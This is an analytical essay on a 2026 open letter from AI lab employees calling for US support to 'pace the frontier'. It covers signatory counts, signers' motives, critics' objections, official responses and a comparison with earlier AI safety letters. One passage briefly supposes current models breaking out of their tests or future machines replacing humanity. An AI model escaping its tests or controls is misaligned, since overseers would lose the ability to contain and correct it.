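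*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to akrolsmir's copy. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta and 18 for other companies. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's five founders, signed as a research scientist at Google.

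CAIS's 2023 list of signatories didn't show what share of AI scientists agreed with its statement. For the lab employees' letter, the share who signed can be estimated because everyone works for a known company. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes calculations by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the evening of the launch by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI laboratory had signed. These figures are rough and don't show how many employees saw the letter and refused to sign. Nearly half the signatures came from the company whose chief executive had signed, so some employees may have signed partly because it was safe to.

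The organisers also let people keep their names off the public list if being named was less safe for them. On launch day, 267 entries, almost a quarter, gave an employer but no name. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified, and the organisers evidently knew the identity of at least one pseudonymous signatory. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers had thought "roon" would be better.

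A nervous engineer can use the named entries, though not the anonymous ones, to find a colleague to approach. In 2023, a critic of CAIS's list had argued that worried academics needed to see people from their own university, not Hinton. An engineer at Google in 2026 could find well over a hundred named colleagues. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. CAIS had wanted something similar from its own text.

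### Why people who opposed a pause could sign

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. He did not survey them, but comments on the letter's website give his account some support. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

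Other signers wanted much more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought that the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment, so the comments don't show how many held each view. Sawyer and Gao could both sign because they agreed that the tools should exist, even if they differed on whether to use them.

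In 2025, Dean Ball criticised the Superintelligence Statement for leaving out how to carry out a moratorium. By July 2026 he worked for OpenAI, and he signed the staff letter, writing that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but that "we need a plan for *how* we will do it". His new job may have influenced his decision to sign, but the decision fits well with his earlier objection.

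Thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, credits three choices of wording. The organisers distinguished preparing to intervene from intervening, wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause or a shutdown, and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Even current and former staff of AI companies had been blunter in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which included human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI.

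Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the organisers had conceded too much to get signatures. He objected most strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which in his view presents AI as a good thing that needs only slightly more care. He also found the opening, in which AI "could help create a dramatically better future", much too mild. If bridge engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, he wrote, it would look bad for them to begin a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring. He also noted that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking out of their tests or future machines replacing humanity. A senator might well read it the first way while many signers meant the second. Schneier had the opposite problem with the extinction statement, because readers thought he feared something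 worse than he did.

Critics of the companies were not satisfied either. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. It also quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "They could just stop." Others suspected big companies of trying to keep smaller rivals out. People had already raised versions of all three objections against the pause letter or the extinction statement.

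The companies were not united. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Thezvi noticed that Musk's company, xAI, was missing from the main groups of signers.

### The response from officials

Ted Lieu, the congressman who had signed the extinction statement, linked the staff letter to a proposed bill for an AI kill switch. SiliconANGLE published *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) on 3 August, six days after the letter came out. The letter probably did not prompt the framework, because officials would have needed more than six days to write it. Altman had already said he and the White House had discussed the need to pace AI.

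The companies' employees had asked the government to act first, but five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to do so. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, the main sponsors of their states' AI safety laws, called on the laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework immediately and let outsiders verify it. They said they were addressing the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The statement did not mention the employees' letter but used its phrase "pace the frontier".

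On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" of improvements in AI's capabilities. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) reports that he still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature, because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. Altman and Musk both said they shared Amodei's concerns.

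President Trump blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he feared China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". China dismissed the executives' campaign as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

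These replies address Amodei's essay and the statements around it more than the July letter, but they show that support from the heads of the laboratories, which FLI lacked in 2023, was not enough to persuade the administration. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive that month. Amodei has continued the campaign with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken.

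### Does a demand drive lab leaders away?

| Text | Length | Demand or claim | Signatures | Heads of leading laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | Four paragraphs | More safety research | More than 150 at first | DeepMind's founders signed |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | A list of principles | Care in developing AI | Not comparable | Some agreed |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | A halt of at least six months | About 30,000 | None from the major companies |
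| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Extinction risk is a global priority | More than 350 at release | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | 30 words | Prohibition until two conditions hold | 134,015 by June 2026 | None |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | About 160 words | US support for tools to pace AI | 1,324 by early August | Anthropic |

Lab leaders have sometimes signed letters that make demands. DeepMind's founders signed one in 2015, and Amodei signed one in 2026. The work would fall to researchers under the 2015 letter and to governments under the 2026 letter, so a chief executive could sign either without promising to change anything at his company. The leaders avoided the two texts that would have restricted their own companies.

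The leaders' interests do not explain everything. Less than two months after the staff letter, Amodei was asking for a slowdown that would restrict Anthropic, though he wanted other companies and governments to take part. The steps he promised to take alone, as NPR reports them, were to let outside evaluators into the company to track its safety practices and report incidents. By July 2026 the laboratories' models had changed a great deal, and by his own account that changed his mind. If he had kept his 2023 views, he might not have signed even the milder request that month.

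FLI's Superintelligence Statement shows that a short demand can attract a huge and politically mixed list of supporters. But it had some of the same problems as the pause letter. FLI again left a key term loosely defined, critics again asked how anyone would carry out the demand, and the largest companies again carried on as before. The staff letter is five times as long, yet Dean Ball found it easier to sign. What a letter asked for seems to have mattered more to people like him than its length.

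Six texts are far too few to separate the effects of length, demand, signers and timing. FLI wrote four of them, so those four also reflect its contacts and habits. The 2015 letter came out almost eight years before ChatGPT, when hardly any voters had used a chatbot, and the staff letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Organisers had also been watching one another, so in 2026 they could avoid the word "pause" because they had seen how people reacted to it in 2023.
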